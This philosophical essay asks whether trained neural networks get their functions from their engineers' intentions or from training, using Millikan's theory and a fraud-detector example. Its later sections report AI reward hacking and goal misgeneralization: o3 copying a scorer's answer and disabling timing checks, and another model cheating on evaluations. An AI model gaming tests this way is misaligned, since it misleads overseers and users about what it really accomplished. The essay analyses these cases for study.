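Nobody chose the weights of a trained network one by one, but engineers commonly choose a complete set of them. They do this when they save a network at several points during training, test the saved versions and release one.

Suppose the bank's engineers save an early, a middle and a late version. To compare them, they have investigators identify the 50 frauds among 5,000 new payments.

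| Version | Frauds flagged | Honest payments flagged | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 31 of 50 | 12 of 4,950 | 31 |
| Middle | 44 of 50 | 15 of 4,950 | 21 |
| Late | 43 of 50 | 40 of 4,950 | 47 |

The late version has the lowest loss on the training labels because it has learned more of the customers' mistakes. The engineers release the middle version because it makes the fewest mistakes about fraud. Their intention has affected which weights the bank uses, even though the late version had the better score on the optimizer's measure.

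This choice strengthens the engineers' claim to be producers of the network. They ran the training to have versions to choose from, and choosing one was the last step in making the product, whereas a shopper who picks a can opener from a shelf does not help to produce it.

The choice may give the network a second source of function. The programs running on the bank's machines are copies, in Millikan's sense, of the saved middle version, because if the saved weights had been different, the copies would have differed correspondingly. The bank made these copies because the saved version flagged frauds in the test, so flagging fraud is a direct function of the copies under the copying clause. One round of copying is a short history, but Millikan's definition sets no minimum. The case would be stronger if the bank first used the network in one country and then installed more copies because the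 network had caught frauds there.

The same reasoning can apply to a component. Suppose the address unit is absent from the early version and present in the middle one. If someone switched it off in the middle version, the network would flag only 32 frauds and would still flag the same 15 honest payments. That makes 33 mistakes, two more than the early version, so the engineers would have released the early version. The address unit's effect on the test is part of why copies of it exist, so those copies have the direct function of signalling new addresses to help catch fraud. The engineers don't need to know about the unit, just as Griffiths's toolmakers didn't need to know about balance.

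This route gives no function to the idle unit, which the bank copied along with everything else. Switching it off would have changed nothing in the test, so its presence in the copies is a by-product, like the thumping of the heart. The choice also gives no function to a unit whose effects were too small to influence which version the engineers released, or whose effects appear only with kinds of payment that the test left out.

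The result also depends on how the engineers test. If they had used customers' disputes as test labels, they might well have released the late version. The copies would then exist because the saved version matched disputes, and matching disputes would be their direct function, even though the engineers intended to release a fraud detector. Choosing among versions therefore supports the intended function only as far as the test measures what the engineers want.

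### Training against a written document

Developers of chatbots can also bring their intentions into training by writing them down. In 2022 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbots, described one such method, called Constitutional AI. The company's researchers wrote a list of principles for how a model should respond. In the first stage, a model criticised and revised its own responses using these principles, and the researchers trained it on the revisions. In the second, a model judged which of two responses fitted a principle better, and the researchers used these judgments to decide which responses to reward.

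A document used in this way can make an intention more definite. For example, the team that wanted its model to be both agreeable and useful could write that accuracy matters more than pleasing the user. If the team trains the model by that rule, the model is supposed to point out the flaws in a bad business plan.

The document must guide the training to give the model a function. If a company published the same principles after training had ended and changed nothing in the model, the principles would give the model no function, just as the manager's hope that the fraud detector would reduce complaints gave the detector none. The document might still describe what the makers had intended all along, and it would then be evidence of the model's function but not a source of it.

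Training a model on a written rule does not guarantee that the model follows it. The judge that compares responses can misread the rule or prefer a confident, well-written answer to a correct one. These mistakes have the same effect as the customers' mistaken disputes, because the optimizer responds to the judgments the judge actually made.

A document of this kind also covers responses in much more detail than the parts that produce them. A rule about accuracy applies to the model's answers to users and doesn't assign a job to any particular unit. A unit that helps the model notice errors in a business plan could still derive a function from the rule, since the developers trained the model to get parts that would help it follow the rule. For that unit, as for the address unit, the developers' words specify only the result it should help bring about. To find out how it is supposed to help,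 we would have to look at what happened to it in training.

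## Does training give a network functions of its own?

The bank's engineers hoped that training would produce useful parts, but they did not assign a particular job to any learned part. On one theory, the function of a part is whatever it did that caused training to keep it, regardless of what anyone intended. By this theory, the address unit has a function, and so does the unit that responds to unfamiliar shop names, even though that unit catches no fraud.

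Biology makes this theory attractive. The function of hearts is to pump blood, though nobody intended them to. If natural selection can give functions to parts that nobody designed, perhaps training can give them to parts of a network.

### The argument from selection

Goldstein and Levinstein describe training as "a form of artificial selection" and tie the function of a set of weights to its role in lowering the loss. They don't mention the engineers' plans in their argument, and it doesn't require anyone to know what the weights do.

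Coelho Mollo and Millière develop a fuller version for language models. On their account, an internal state represents something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection gave it the function of doing so. They count learning as a kind of selection. A language model's immediate function is to predict the next word, but they argue that it can also acquire wider functions, which it performs by predicting words.

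Their main argument concerns the later phase of training, in which people rate a model's answers. If the raters reward factual accuracy, an answer's success depends on how the world is. Training then keeps internal states that help the model give true answers, and those states acquire the function of tracking the relevant facts. A model that often gets facts wrong can still have states with this function.

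More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that predicting text can be enough. People can describe a situation in a vast number of ways. A model could memorise the descriptions, but it would need far fewer weights to infer the situation from the text and predict the words from that. Training therefore favours internal states that track situations.

Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time.

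A probe might pick up information that the model never uses, so researchers also changed the internal activity directly. In one experiment, Neel Nanda and colleagues altered the activity that marked a piece as the opponent's so that it marked the piece as the player's own. The model's predictions changed to match the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these internal states have the function of carrying information about the board, because carrying it helped the model predict moves. But Othello has strict rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect training on ordinary text to produce such functions only in limited domains.

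In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), Patrick Butlin argues that a model that only predicts text performs only linguistic tasks, and so cannot represent concrete objects such as trees. A chatbot is a better candidate because it may have tasks that concern the world outside language. On this view, it matters what task the system was performing, not only that training kept a state.

Nicholas Shea explains in more detail how learning can create functions in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). Roughly, an outcome is one of a system's functions if the system produces it across a range of inputs and circumstances and some process has stabilized it. Natural selection and learning from feedback can both stabilize outcomes. Suppose a girl practises throwing a ball into a basket until she rarely misses. Her hits and misses explain why she now throws as she does, so on Shea's account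 getting the ball into the basket is a function of her throwing. A network in training gets similar feedback from the loss.

Shea doesn't require the girl's latest throw to be a copy of an earlier one, but Millikan does require copying. On her account, the address unit has the direct function of signalling new addresses only if it is a copy of earlier units that signalled them, and exists partly because they did.

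### Is an updated network a copy of the old one?

By Millikan's definition of copying, a different old weight should have led to a correspondingly different new one. In the model with a single weight, where the input is 2, the target 6 and the learning rate 0.05, each step follows this formula:

new w = w − 0.05 × 4(2w − 6) = 0.6w + 1.2

The new weight does depend on the old one. A weight of 1 becomes 1.8, and a weight of 2 would have become 2.4. But each step shrinks the difference between two starting weights to 60 per cent of its previous size.

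| Starting weight | Target | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.80 | 2.28 | 2.99 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.40 | 2.64 | 2.99 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.20 | 2.92 | 3.98 |

After ten steps, starting the weight at 1 or 2 makes almost no difference to its value, but changing the target from 6 to 8 makes a large one. With a learning rate of 0.125 and a target of 6, a single step would take any starting weight to 3. The trained weight therefore depends on the target and hardly at all on the starting weight, much as a chameleon's colour depends on the log it sits on. This makes it a good example of an adapted device, though not of a copy.

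Large networks usually preserve much more from one step to the next. An update typically changes each weight only slightly, and many different sets of weights may fit the data about equally well, so the starting weights still affect the result. If the address unit signalled new addresses before a small update, it will almost certainly signal them afterwards, and it will do so because it did before. In that respect, the later unit meets Millikan's definition of a copy.

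One could object that training changes a single address unit rather than copying it, just as a child's heart grows without being copied. But a training program can either overwrite the old weights or write the new ones to a separate file, and it would be strange if the unit's function depended on which it did. In a Brains Blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid the problem by requiring only that carrying information helped the system's "persistence and/or reproduction". This is broader than Millikan's clause, which requires copying.

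### Did training keep the unit because of what it did?

Even if the updated unit is a copy, it has a function of its own only if it exists because earlier units did what it does. Gradient descent differs from natural selection here because it does not try several weights and keep the best. When the weight in the small model moved from 1 to 1.8, no model with a weight of 1.8 had ever run. The optimizer calculated the slope of the loss at 1 and moved the weight accordingly. The new weight exists because the old one failed, giving an output of 2 when the target was 6.

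Another optimizer could have reached the same number by trial and error. Suppose a program makes three versions of the model, with weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.8, and their squared errors are 25, 16 and 5.76. The program discards the first two and copies the third. Those copies exist because an earlier model with that weight came closest to the target, so coming close to the target is their direct function under the copying clause. Engineers sometimes use such optimizers, called evolutionary algorithms, but they usually train large networks by gradient descent.

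Any theory that bases functions on history implies that two models with the same weights can have different functions because of how training found those weights, though this may seem arbitrary. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a language model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained model. They conclude that its internal states have no functions, although even a little training would begin to provide some. They also imagine a model that reaches the same weights by predicting text, without the later training. Its states could have only the functions that text prediction can give.

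The one-weight model makes gradient descent look less like selection than it is, because it leaves out what the parts of a network do. Consider the connection from the address unit to the bank's fraud score. In a simple network, each unit adds its activity, multiplied by the strength of its connection, to the score. If a disputed payment should score 1 and any other payment 0, the optimizer changes the connection as follows:

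change = learning rate × 2 × (target − score) × activity

Suppose a disputed payment gets a score of only 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.05 and an activity of 1, the connection grows by 0.05 × 2 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.07. If the unit is inactive, the connection stays the same. For an undisputed payment with the same score and an activity of 1, the connection shrinks by 0.03. The connection becomes strong because the unit was active on disputed payments that the network had scored too low. The unit's past activity therefore helps to explain why its connection is now strong, which is close to what the copying clause requires.

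Training also holds successful weights in place. At a weight of 3, the small model's output is 6, so the gradient is zero and the weight doesn't change. If a fault changed the weight to 3.5, the next step would move it back toward 3, to 3.3. The idle unit's weights also stay roughly constant, but only because they don't affect the score, and training would not correct a small change to them. We can therefore distinguish a weight that feedback has stabilized, in Shea's sense, from one that training has merely left alone.

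### Garson's population requirement

On Garson's theory, a thing can get a function by outlasting its competitors, but not everything that lasts has a function. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, and nobody thinks their hardness is for anything. Garson therefore requires differential retention within a population, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. Synapses can meet this requirement because the brain may strengthen one at the expense of another, whereas one rock's hardness normally makes no difference to how long its neighbours last.

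The successive values of a single weight are not a population in this sense. The values 1 and 1.8 did not compete, because the optimizer turned one into the other. The units within a network are better candidates. Suppose units A and B both respond to new addresses, and each adds the product of its incoming and outgoing weights to the score. A's weights are both 0.5 and B's are both 0.1, so A adds 0.25 and B adds 0.01.

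If the target is 1, each step of gradient descent multiplies all four weights by the same factor, and the weights stop growing when the two contributions add up to 1. A then contributes about 0.96 and B about 0.04. Without A, B would have grown until it contributed the whole amount. A's growth therefore limits B's, which is the kind of interaction Garson requires.

However, B is still in the network, and training has changed both units instead of choosing between them. Garson distinguishes selection among existing structures in the brain from the construction of new ones, and on his theory only selection creates functions. Gradient descent seems to involve some of both. The engineers could make it more like selection by fixing the units' incoming weights at random values and training only the outgoing ones. Training would then strengthen or weaken existing detectors without changing what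 they detect.

Competition also becomes clearer when engineers use weight decay, a common method that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. At 1 per cent a step, a weight that doesn't help lower the loss shrinks by half in about 69 steps, so a strong connection normally lasts only if it helps lower the loss. Engineers may also prune a trained network by deleting its weakest connections. If the bank deletes B's connections and keeps A's, A has outlasted a competitor because it contributed more.

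Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which something similar happened during training. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on modular addition, which works like a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network first memorised its examples, then developed a general method equivalent to adding by moving around a circle. They found that training then removed the parts that had memorised examples, which they link to weight decay. The parts behind the general method plausibly lasted because they gave correct sums with smaller weights. This is probably the best case for saying that parts of a network have functions on Garson's theory.

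When people rank a chatbot's answers to the same question, those answers really compete. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so training can make one answer more probable only by making others less probable. If the chatbot now tends to give short answers because its earlier short answers ranked highly, that tendency plausibly has a function on both Garson's theory and Millikan's. We have to know why those answers ranked highly to say what the function is.

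### What does training select for?

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, disagrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about what training selects for. It argues that models trained only to predict text represent co-occurrence statistics, or which words tend to appear together. On its account, fine-tuning, the further training that includes ratings, then redirects representation towards the beliefs people express in text and in their judgments of the model's output. The paper also argues that understanding doesn't require representations of the world, so it doesn't conclude that such models are incapable of understanding.

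Othello-GPT is weaker evidence against this view than it seems. The list of moves in a game completely determines where the pieces are, so a state that tracks the board also tracks a pattern in the text. In one version of the experiment, a program generated the games by choosing legal moves at random, so there was never a physical board to represent. Most text doesn't determine the facts it describes in this way. A newspaper can report rain when there was none, and a model trained on many such reports would predict the next one better by tracking what newspapers report than by tracking the weather.

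Ratings raise a similar problem. Suppose the raters believe the myth that people use only ten per cent of their brains, and they reward answers that repeat it. The model's states misrepresent the brain if their function is to track facts, but they may be accurate if their function is to track human beliefs. The way training works favours the second description. Training would have kept different states if the raters had believed something else about the brain, but the same states if the facts had been different and nobody had noticed.

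Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the facts also help explain the ratings, because raters check answers and usually prefer true ones. This reply is reasonable, and the same kind of dispute arises about animals. Goldstein and Levinstein mention Karen Neander's view that some perceptual states in toads represent small, dark, moving things, because responding to such things helped toads catch flies. One could also say that the states represent flies, since catching flies is what helped the toads survive. Both evolutionary and training histories can support more than one description of what a state is for.

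They could also reply that the developers told the raters to reward accuracy, but that appeals to the developers' intention. Training reinforces a false answer that gets a high rating, so the answer is a failure only by the developers' standard. The model may therefore get the function of giving true answers from the developers, and the function of giving answers that raters believe from training. Coelho Mollo and Millière and the ICML paper could then both be right, because they would be describing different functions of the same model.

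There is less room for this dispute when rewards don't depend on anyone's opinion. Developers also train language models to write software by running automatic tests on the code and basing the reward on what the code does. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss models that learn to control robots from camera images and spoken or written instructions. If training keeps a state because it helped a robot pick up a cup, the success depended on where the cup was, not on what anyone believed about it.

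In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into simple actions for a robot, but nobody trains the model further on whether those actions succeed. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that merely connecting the model to the robot does not add to what the model's states represent.

### Would training-based functions replace derived ones?

An item can meet both of Millikan's clauses, so showing that a unit has a function from training does not show that it has none from the engineers. Suppose we accept a theory that counts what training keeps as a source of functions. The parts of the bank's network would then have the following functions:

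| Part | Function derived from the engineers' intention | Training-based function |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | Flag fraud | Match customers' disputes |
| Address unit | Help flag fraud by signalling new addresses | Help match disputes by signalling new addresses |
| Shop-name unit | Help flag fraud | Help match disputes by signalling unfamiliar shop names |
| Idle unit | Unclear | None |

The address unit performs both its training-based function and its derived function by doing the same thing. The shop-name unit performs only its training-based function. It still has a derived function, because mistaken labels don't stop it from being a product of the engineers' training run.

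The theories of training also allow a system's makers to contribute to its functions. Shea counts intentional design as an alternative to stabilization, so a system can have a function because somebody designed it to produce some outcome. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that engineers' design and implementation choices are part of the selection that an AI system undergoes. The abstract of a talk at Umeå University applies teleosemantics to Word2Vec, an early method for representing words as lists of numbers, and describes the role of intentions in artifacts' functions as debated.

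Training-based functions are often more specific than derived ones, since the engineers intended only to get units that respond to whatever indicates fraud. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model's states may have partly "alien" contents, because they track features that matter for prediction or reward but don't match any human concept. The bank's network might contain a unit for some unnamed combination of time, price and postcode. Nobody could have intended that unit except as "something that indicates fraud".

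Derived functions, on the other hand, don't require a history of success. Suppose the engineers stop training immediately after an update that makes a unit respond to foreign currency for the first time. Training cannot have kept the response because of what it did, so the response has no training-based function yet. But it does have the derived function of helping to get fraud flagged, because that was the purpose of the training run that produced it.

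## What counts as malfunction when intention and training disagree?

Suppose the engineers give the bank's network the function of flagging fraud, and training gives it the function of matching customers' disputes. Whether the network is working then depends on which function we have in mind. Take the bank's two imaginary networks again: the dispute matcher flags exactly the 120 disputed payments, and the fraud finder flags exactly the 100 frauds. They disagree about 40 payments, and each standard counts those 40 against one network or the other:

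| Standard | Errors by the dispute matcher | Errors by the fraud finder |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers' intention to flag fraud | 40 | 0 |
| Training on customers' disputes | 0 | 40 |
| Deployment to flag fraud | 40 | 0 |
| Deployment to forecast disputes | 0 | 40 |

The intention and deployment accounts agree as long as the bank uses the networks for the job its engineers had in mind. They disagree if the customer-service department borrows both networks to forecast how many disputes it will have to handle. On the deployment account, the dispute matcher does this new job perfectly and the fraud finder makes 40 errors, although nobody has changed a weight. On the intention account, the assessment of both networks stays the same because the customer-service department didn't make them.

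The training-based verdict on the fraud finder follows from the account, because training penalised each of the network's 40 disagreements with the labels. The verdict still sounds odd, since this is the network the bank hoped for.

Millikan can accept both verdicts. Both networks have the derived function of flagging fraud. If matching disputes is also one of their functions, each network performs one function and fails at the other, like the bee's faulty dance. According to the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning*, Millikan thinks that people also have many purposes that can conflict, and that no clear line separates the purposes of a whole person from those of a part. For example, when a patient blinks while trying to hold an eye open for an optician, the blink reflex performs its function even though the patient fails to do what they intended.

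A network can make errors without being faulty. If the engineers meant to build a fraud detector that catches at least 85 of the 100 frauds and stops no more than 50 honest payments, the dispute matcher does what they intended. Its 40 errors are still errors, because the network is for flagging fraud, but the bank could not return it as defective.

### Malfunction or design error?

An engineer might say that the dispute matcher isn't malfunctioning, even if 40 errors are too many, because it does what its weights make it do, every copy does the same, and the mistake was to use disputes as labels. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), in *On malfunctioning software*, defend a similar view of software in general. In their terms, an artifact dysfunctions if it sometimes or always fails to do what it is supposed to do. It misfunctions if it does what it is supposed to do but also has unintended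 and undesirable effects. They argue that a program, considered as a design and not as a copy on a particular machine, can misfunction in a limited sense but cannot dysfunction.

The dispute matcher's 10 missed frauds look like dysfunction. Its 30 false alarms are harder to classify. They are unwanted side effects if the network's function is to flag frauds, but further failures if its function is to separate frauds from honest payments.

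In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, de Haas and Houkes (2025) dispute the claim that every software failure without a hardware fault is a design error. They identify two presuppositions behind it, one of which they call "complete control". The claim assumes that software is self-contained and fixes what the machines running it will do. They argue that modern software and computers are too complex for that, and that questions about what failed and why generally have no single clear answer.

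Complete control is even less plausible for a trained network, since nobody chose the weights. Even if the engineers were wrong to rely on disputes, a design error does not rule out malfunction. Christopher Robin's brake, for example, malfunctions when it fails to stop the train, even though his design caused the failure.

### When the reward is wrong

A well-known program of the 2010s went wrong in much the same way as the dispute matcher. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned it.

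Most people take the goal of CoastRunners to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives players points for hitting targets along the route, not for making progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers assumed the score would reflect how well the program raced. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored 20 per cent higher on average than human players.

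The program failed by the researchers' intention, because they wanted it to race, although it was a great success by the standard of training. The researchers also intended it to get a high score, since that was what they rewarded, but only because they thought a high score would go with good racing. Ana might similarly intend the wheel of her can opener to be sharp because she thinks a sharp wheel will cut lids. If the wheel is sharp but doesn't cut lids, she has got one thing she intended, but the can opener still doesn't work.

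### When the reward is right

A program can also pursue the wrong thing when the reward is right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The program received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

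The researchers then tested the program on levels with the coin in a random place. It still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, which happens when a program keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue something other than what training rewarded. They distinguish it from cases like the boat race, because the boat scored highly on the reward it was trained on, while the CoinRun program scored poorly.

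In CoinRun, the program's behavior in training is compatible with both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level, so it doesn't establish that training gave the program the function of reaching the end. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers the set of goals that are compatible with a trained program's behavior in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a formal argument that such ambiguity between goals may produce goal misgeneralization.

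However, a goal can fit a program's behaviour without being the reason training kept that behaviour. The program earned its reward by touching the coin. If the coin had been somewhere else, reaching the wall would have earned nothing. Training strengthened the habit of running right because it led to the coin, so the better answer on a training-based theory is that running right is for getting the coin.

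Langosco and colleagues used another game that makes this clearer. The program moved through a maze of keys and locked chests. Each chest took one key, and only opening a chest earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In a test with twice as many keys as chests, the program went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Training had strengthened key-collecting only because keys opened chests, so it would be strange to count collecting the useless keys as a success.

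On this reading, intention and training agree that the CoinRun program fails, since it was both trained and wanted to fetch coins. In Millikan's terms, a coin at the end of the level was a normal condition for running to the right to do its job. When the coin is elsewhere, that condition is missing, as it is when a coffee machine has no coffee in it. The dispute matcher is different because it makes its 40 errors on the same payments it was trained on.

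The training history may still not settle whether running right was for touching the coin or for ending the level, because touching the coin also ended the level. Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, accepts that it is often indeterminate what natural selection or learning has selected for, but holds that this indeterminacy is local. In CoinRun, training left a few closely related candidate functions open, but it certainly did not select for avoiding coins.

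Langosco and colleagues found that the program went for the coin much more reliably when they placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, placed the coin at random within the rightmost fifth of each level, and the resulting program could find coins anywhere. A later paper, also called *CoinRun* (2023), describes a program that learned to go for the coin by continuing to learn on the test levels, without information about rewards. If running right was already for getting the coin, these changes gave the program a better way of getting it.

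It is also hard to say what single goal the original program had learned. It had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers let the character pass through the end wall, it ran straight through all 114 times it got there. The critic seemed to have learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor seemed to have learned to go right. If a program's function were whatever goal best fits its behaviour, we would first have to decide which part's behaviour to count.

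Langosco and colleagues call the coin the "intended objective", but they designed the experiment to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, so a program that fetched every coin would have been of little use to them. On Millikan's theory, running past the coin may have been what this program was for, much as a practice lock is for being picked. The usual verdict that the program failed assumes that its makers wanted it to fetch the coin.

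The bank could have a similar problem even if investigators corrected every label. Suppose that in the training data, all the frauds and none of the honest payments involve deliveries to new addresses. A network that flagged every new address would match the labels perfectly, but in December it would stop many honest customers from sending gifts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a system can have both problems at once. The bank's network would have both if the investigators had left the mistaken labels in.

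### When a language model cheats

Some language models trained to write software have learned to get high scores without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes several cases from its own tests in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Most involve OpenAI's model o3.

In one test, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and a scoring program compared its output with the correct answer. o3's program found the answer that the scoring program had already calculated, then returned that answer. It also disabled a step needed for accurate timing, so it appeared almost infinitely fast.

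METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on the HCAST tasks and in every run on one of the RE-Bench tasks. It suggests that the difference may be partly because o3 could see the whole scoring program on the RE-Bench tasks. Telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it.

Unlike the boat-racing program, o3 could often state what its users wanted. After it planned to cheat on one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. A model that can state the intended standard may therefore still fail to meet it. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its behaviour did fit the user's intention.

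The training-based verdict is less certain for o3 than for the boat. METR notes that o3 received no reward for its scores on these tests, but infers from the cheating that similar behavior was rewarded in training. If that is right, the tendency to cheat has the training-based function of getting high scores, and o3 was performing that function.

METR had to rely on such guesses about training when deciding what to count as reward hacking. On one programming task, o3 often tried to read a file of answers that did not exist. These attempts could not succeed, but METR counted them because training might have instilled the habit. On another task, the model used operations that the instructions had forbidden. METR left this task out of some of its figures because it could not tell whether the model had learned to break such rules for reward or had forgotten them. In both cases, METR considered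 where the behaviour came from as well as whether it broke the rules.

The choice of standard can also change a measurement. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It defined cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test or using disallowed strategies, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints.

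METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave the model a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

The lower figure estimates how well the model does tasks in the way METR intended, and the higher one estimates how well it gets tasks marked as done by any means. Someone choosing a model to write hospital software would care more about the lower figure. Someone worried about what a model could do if it ignored its instructions might also want the higher one, although exploiting a bug in a test shows only that the model can exploit that bug.

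METR's intention cannot give GPT-5.6 Sol a function under Millikan's production clause, since METR didn't make the model. But OpenAI presumably intended the model to do what its users ask, which would give it a relational function with the user's request as the adaptor. Given METR's request, the model would then be supposed to solve the task within METR's rules. A user's intention can therefore help set the standard for a system without giving it a new function.

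### Explaining behaviour and setting a standard

A training-based function helps explain why a system behaves as it does. The dispute matcher flags honest payments to certain shops because flagging them matched the labels in training. The engineers' intention does not explain those flags, because anyone who knew only that intention would expect the network to let the payments through.

Both kinds of function can set a standard. Goldstein and Levinstein think that optimization, like evolution, creates a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. In *Biofunctions*, Millikan calls any measure from which things can depart a norm, even a numerical average, so this is enough for a norm in her sense. Departing from such a standard need not be bad, as with the letter bomb that fails to explode, so the fraud finder can depart from the standard set by training without needing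 repair.

A deployment function also sets a standard, and it helps explain why people keep a system running. It explains how the system got its weights only if the people who use it also influenced its training.

Much of the disagreement between the accounts is verbal and disappears if we stop using the word "malfunction". Everyone can agree that the dispute matcher does what training rewarded on all 10,000 payments, and that on 40 of them it fails to do what its engineers built it to do. Someone who adds that it is "really" working or "really" broken may only be telling us which standard they care about.

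The disagreement about what counts as malfunction is only partly verbal. Whether the function of running right is to get the coin depends on what caused the program to earn its reward, and we can't settle that by choosing different words. Whether the engineers' intention gives the network any function depends on whether they are among its producers. If teleosemantics is true, people who disagree about the functions of a network's parts will also disagree about whether the network has misrepresented a legitimate payment.

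Keeping both standards also helps to locate a fault. The boat-racing program met the training standard but not its makers' intention, so the reward needed changing. A program that fetches coins in its training levels but misses them elsewhere needs more varied levels, since its reward is already right. If the bank knew only that its network had made 40 errors about fraud, it would not know whether to correct the labels or train the network for longer.

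### Are intended functions idle?

One might still doubt that intended functions explain anything, because we can calculate whether the network will flag a payment from its weights and the payment's details, without knowing what anyone intended. If one engineer built a network to flag fraud and another built one with the same weights to forecast disputes, both networks would flag the same payments.

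If this objection worked, it would also rule out training-based functions, because we can calculate a network's output from its weights without knowing how training produced them. Cummins similarly argued that an organism has a trait because of its genetic program, not because of the trait's effects. Millikan replies in *Biofunctions* that nothing has a single cause. If a trait helped an animal's ancestors survive, that helps explain why the animal exists, and therefore why the trait does, even though the genes are also a cause. Similarly, the weights can explain a flag while something else explains why the bank has a network with those weights.

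In some cases the makers' intention is part of that further explanation. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning project whose developers kept checking the training tasks during training and made 305 fixes across 114 collections of code for these tasks. One set of coding exercises had revealed the names of hidden tests, and another had left the correct solution in the project's version history. Without such fixes, training could have rewarded the system for finding leaked answers. The system's final weights therefore depended partly on what the developers wanted it to learn.

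Intentions also explain why developers correct a finished system. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly used metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after GPT-5.1 launched. The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage "Nerdy", a playful personality that users could select. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked, this reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, and the habit also spread to responses without that personality.

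In the terms of Floridi and colleagues, this was a misfunction, since an answer could do its job well and still mention a goblin. The reward explains why the models talked about goblins, but not why OpenAI removed that reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By the standard of training, there was nothing to correct, so to explain the correction we have to mention what OpenAI wanted its models to do.

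On Millikan's theory, having an intended function consists in having come from the makers' intention in the right way. The function is not a further cause, so when we say that the bank retrained its network because it was failing at its function, we are already mentioning that intention. This is a reply to a critic who could say that OpenAI's intention explains the correction and that nothing is gained by adding that the models had an intended function.

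But this kind of explanation works only if the people who correct or withdraw a system share its makers' aim. Suppose the head of customer service takes charge of the fraud finder and withdraws it because it forecasts disputes badly. The network was doing what its engineers built it to do, so her purpose, rather than the network's intended function, explains why she withdrew it.

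## Does an intended function give a language model's words their meaning?

Unlike a fraud detector, which outputs a score, a language model outputs text that readers take to be about the world. If a chatbot writes "Einstein was born in Ulm", most people would say that the sentence is true. Critics reply that language models are "stochastic parrots", which produce likely strings of words that don't mean anything. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* illustrates the dispute with a random letter generator that happens to produce "Kripke was a philosopher". The output looks like an English sentence about the philosopher Saul Kripke but isn't one.

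Developers build language models on purpose, which may separate a model from the letter generator. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, holds that ChatGPT has a proper function in Millikan's sense, which is to produce true sentences relevant to users' questions. He argues that its outputs are true or false because its designers intended this and succeeded. His claim is about the model's words, and it could be right regardless of what the model's internal states represent.

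### The argument from design

Wheeler contrasts a cliff with a thermostat. The American statesman Daniel Webster took a face-shaped cliff in New Hampshire, the Old Man of the Mountain, for a sculpture by God with a message for humanity. Anyone can interpret the cliff that way, but the interpretation doesn't give it a message. Wheeler's thermostat displays "The temperature is 70.3 F". It has no intentions, but people designed it to state truths, and it does so when it works. Wheeler thinks ChatGPT is like the thermostat. His argument goes roughly as follows:

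1. Marks are true or false, and not merely open to interpretation, if they originate in the right way from a purpose.
2. ChatGPT's designers intended it to produce true sentences relevant to users' questions.
3. The designers succeeded.
4. ChatGPT's sentences are therefore true or false.

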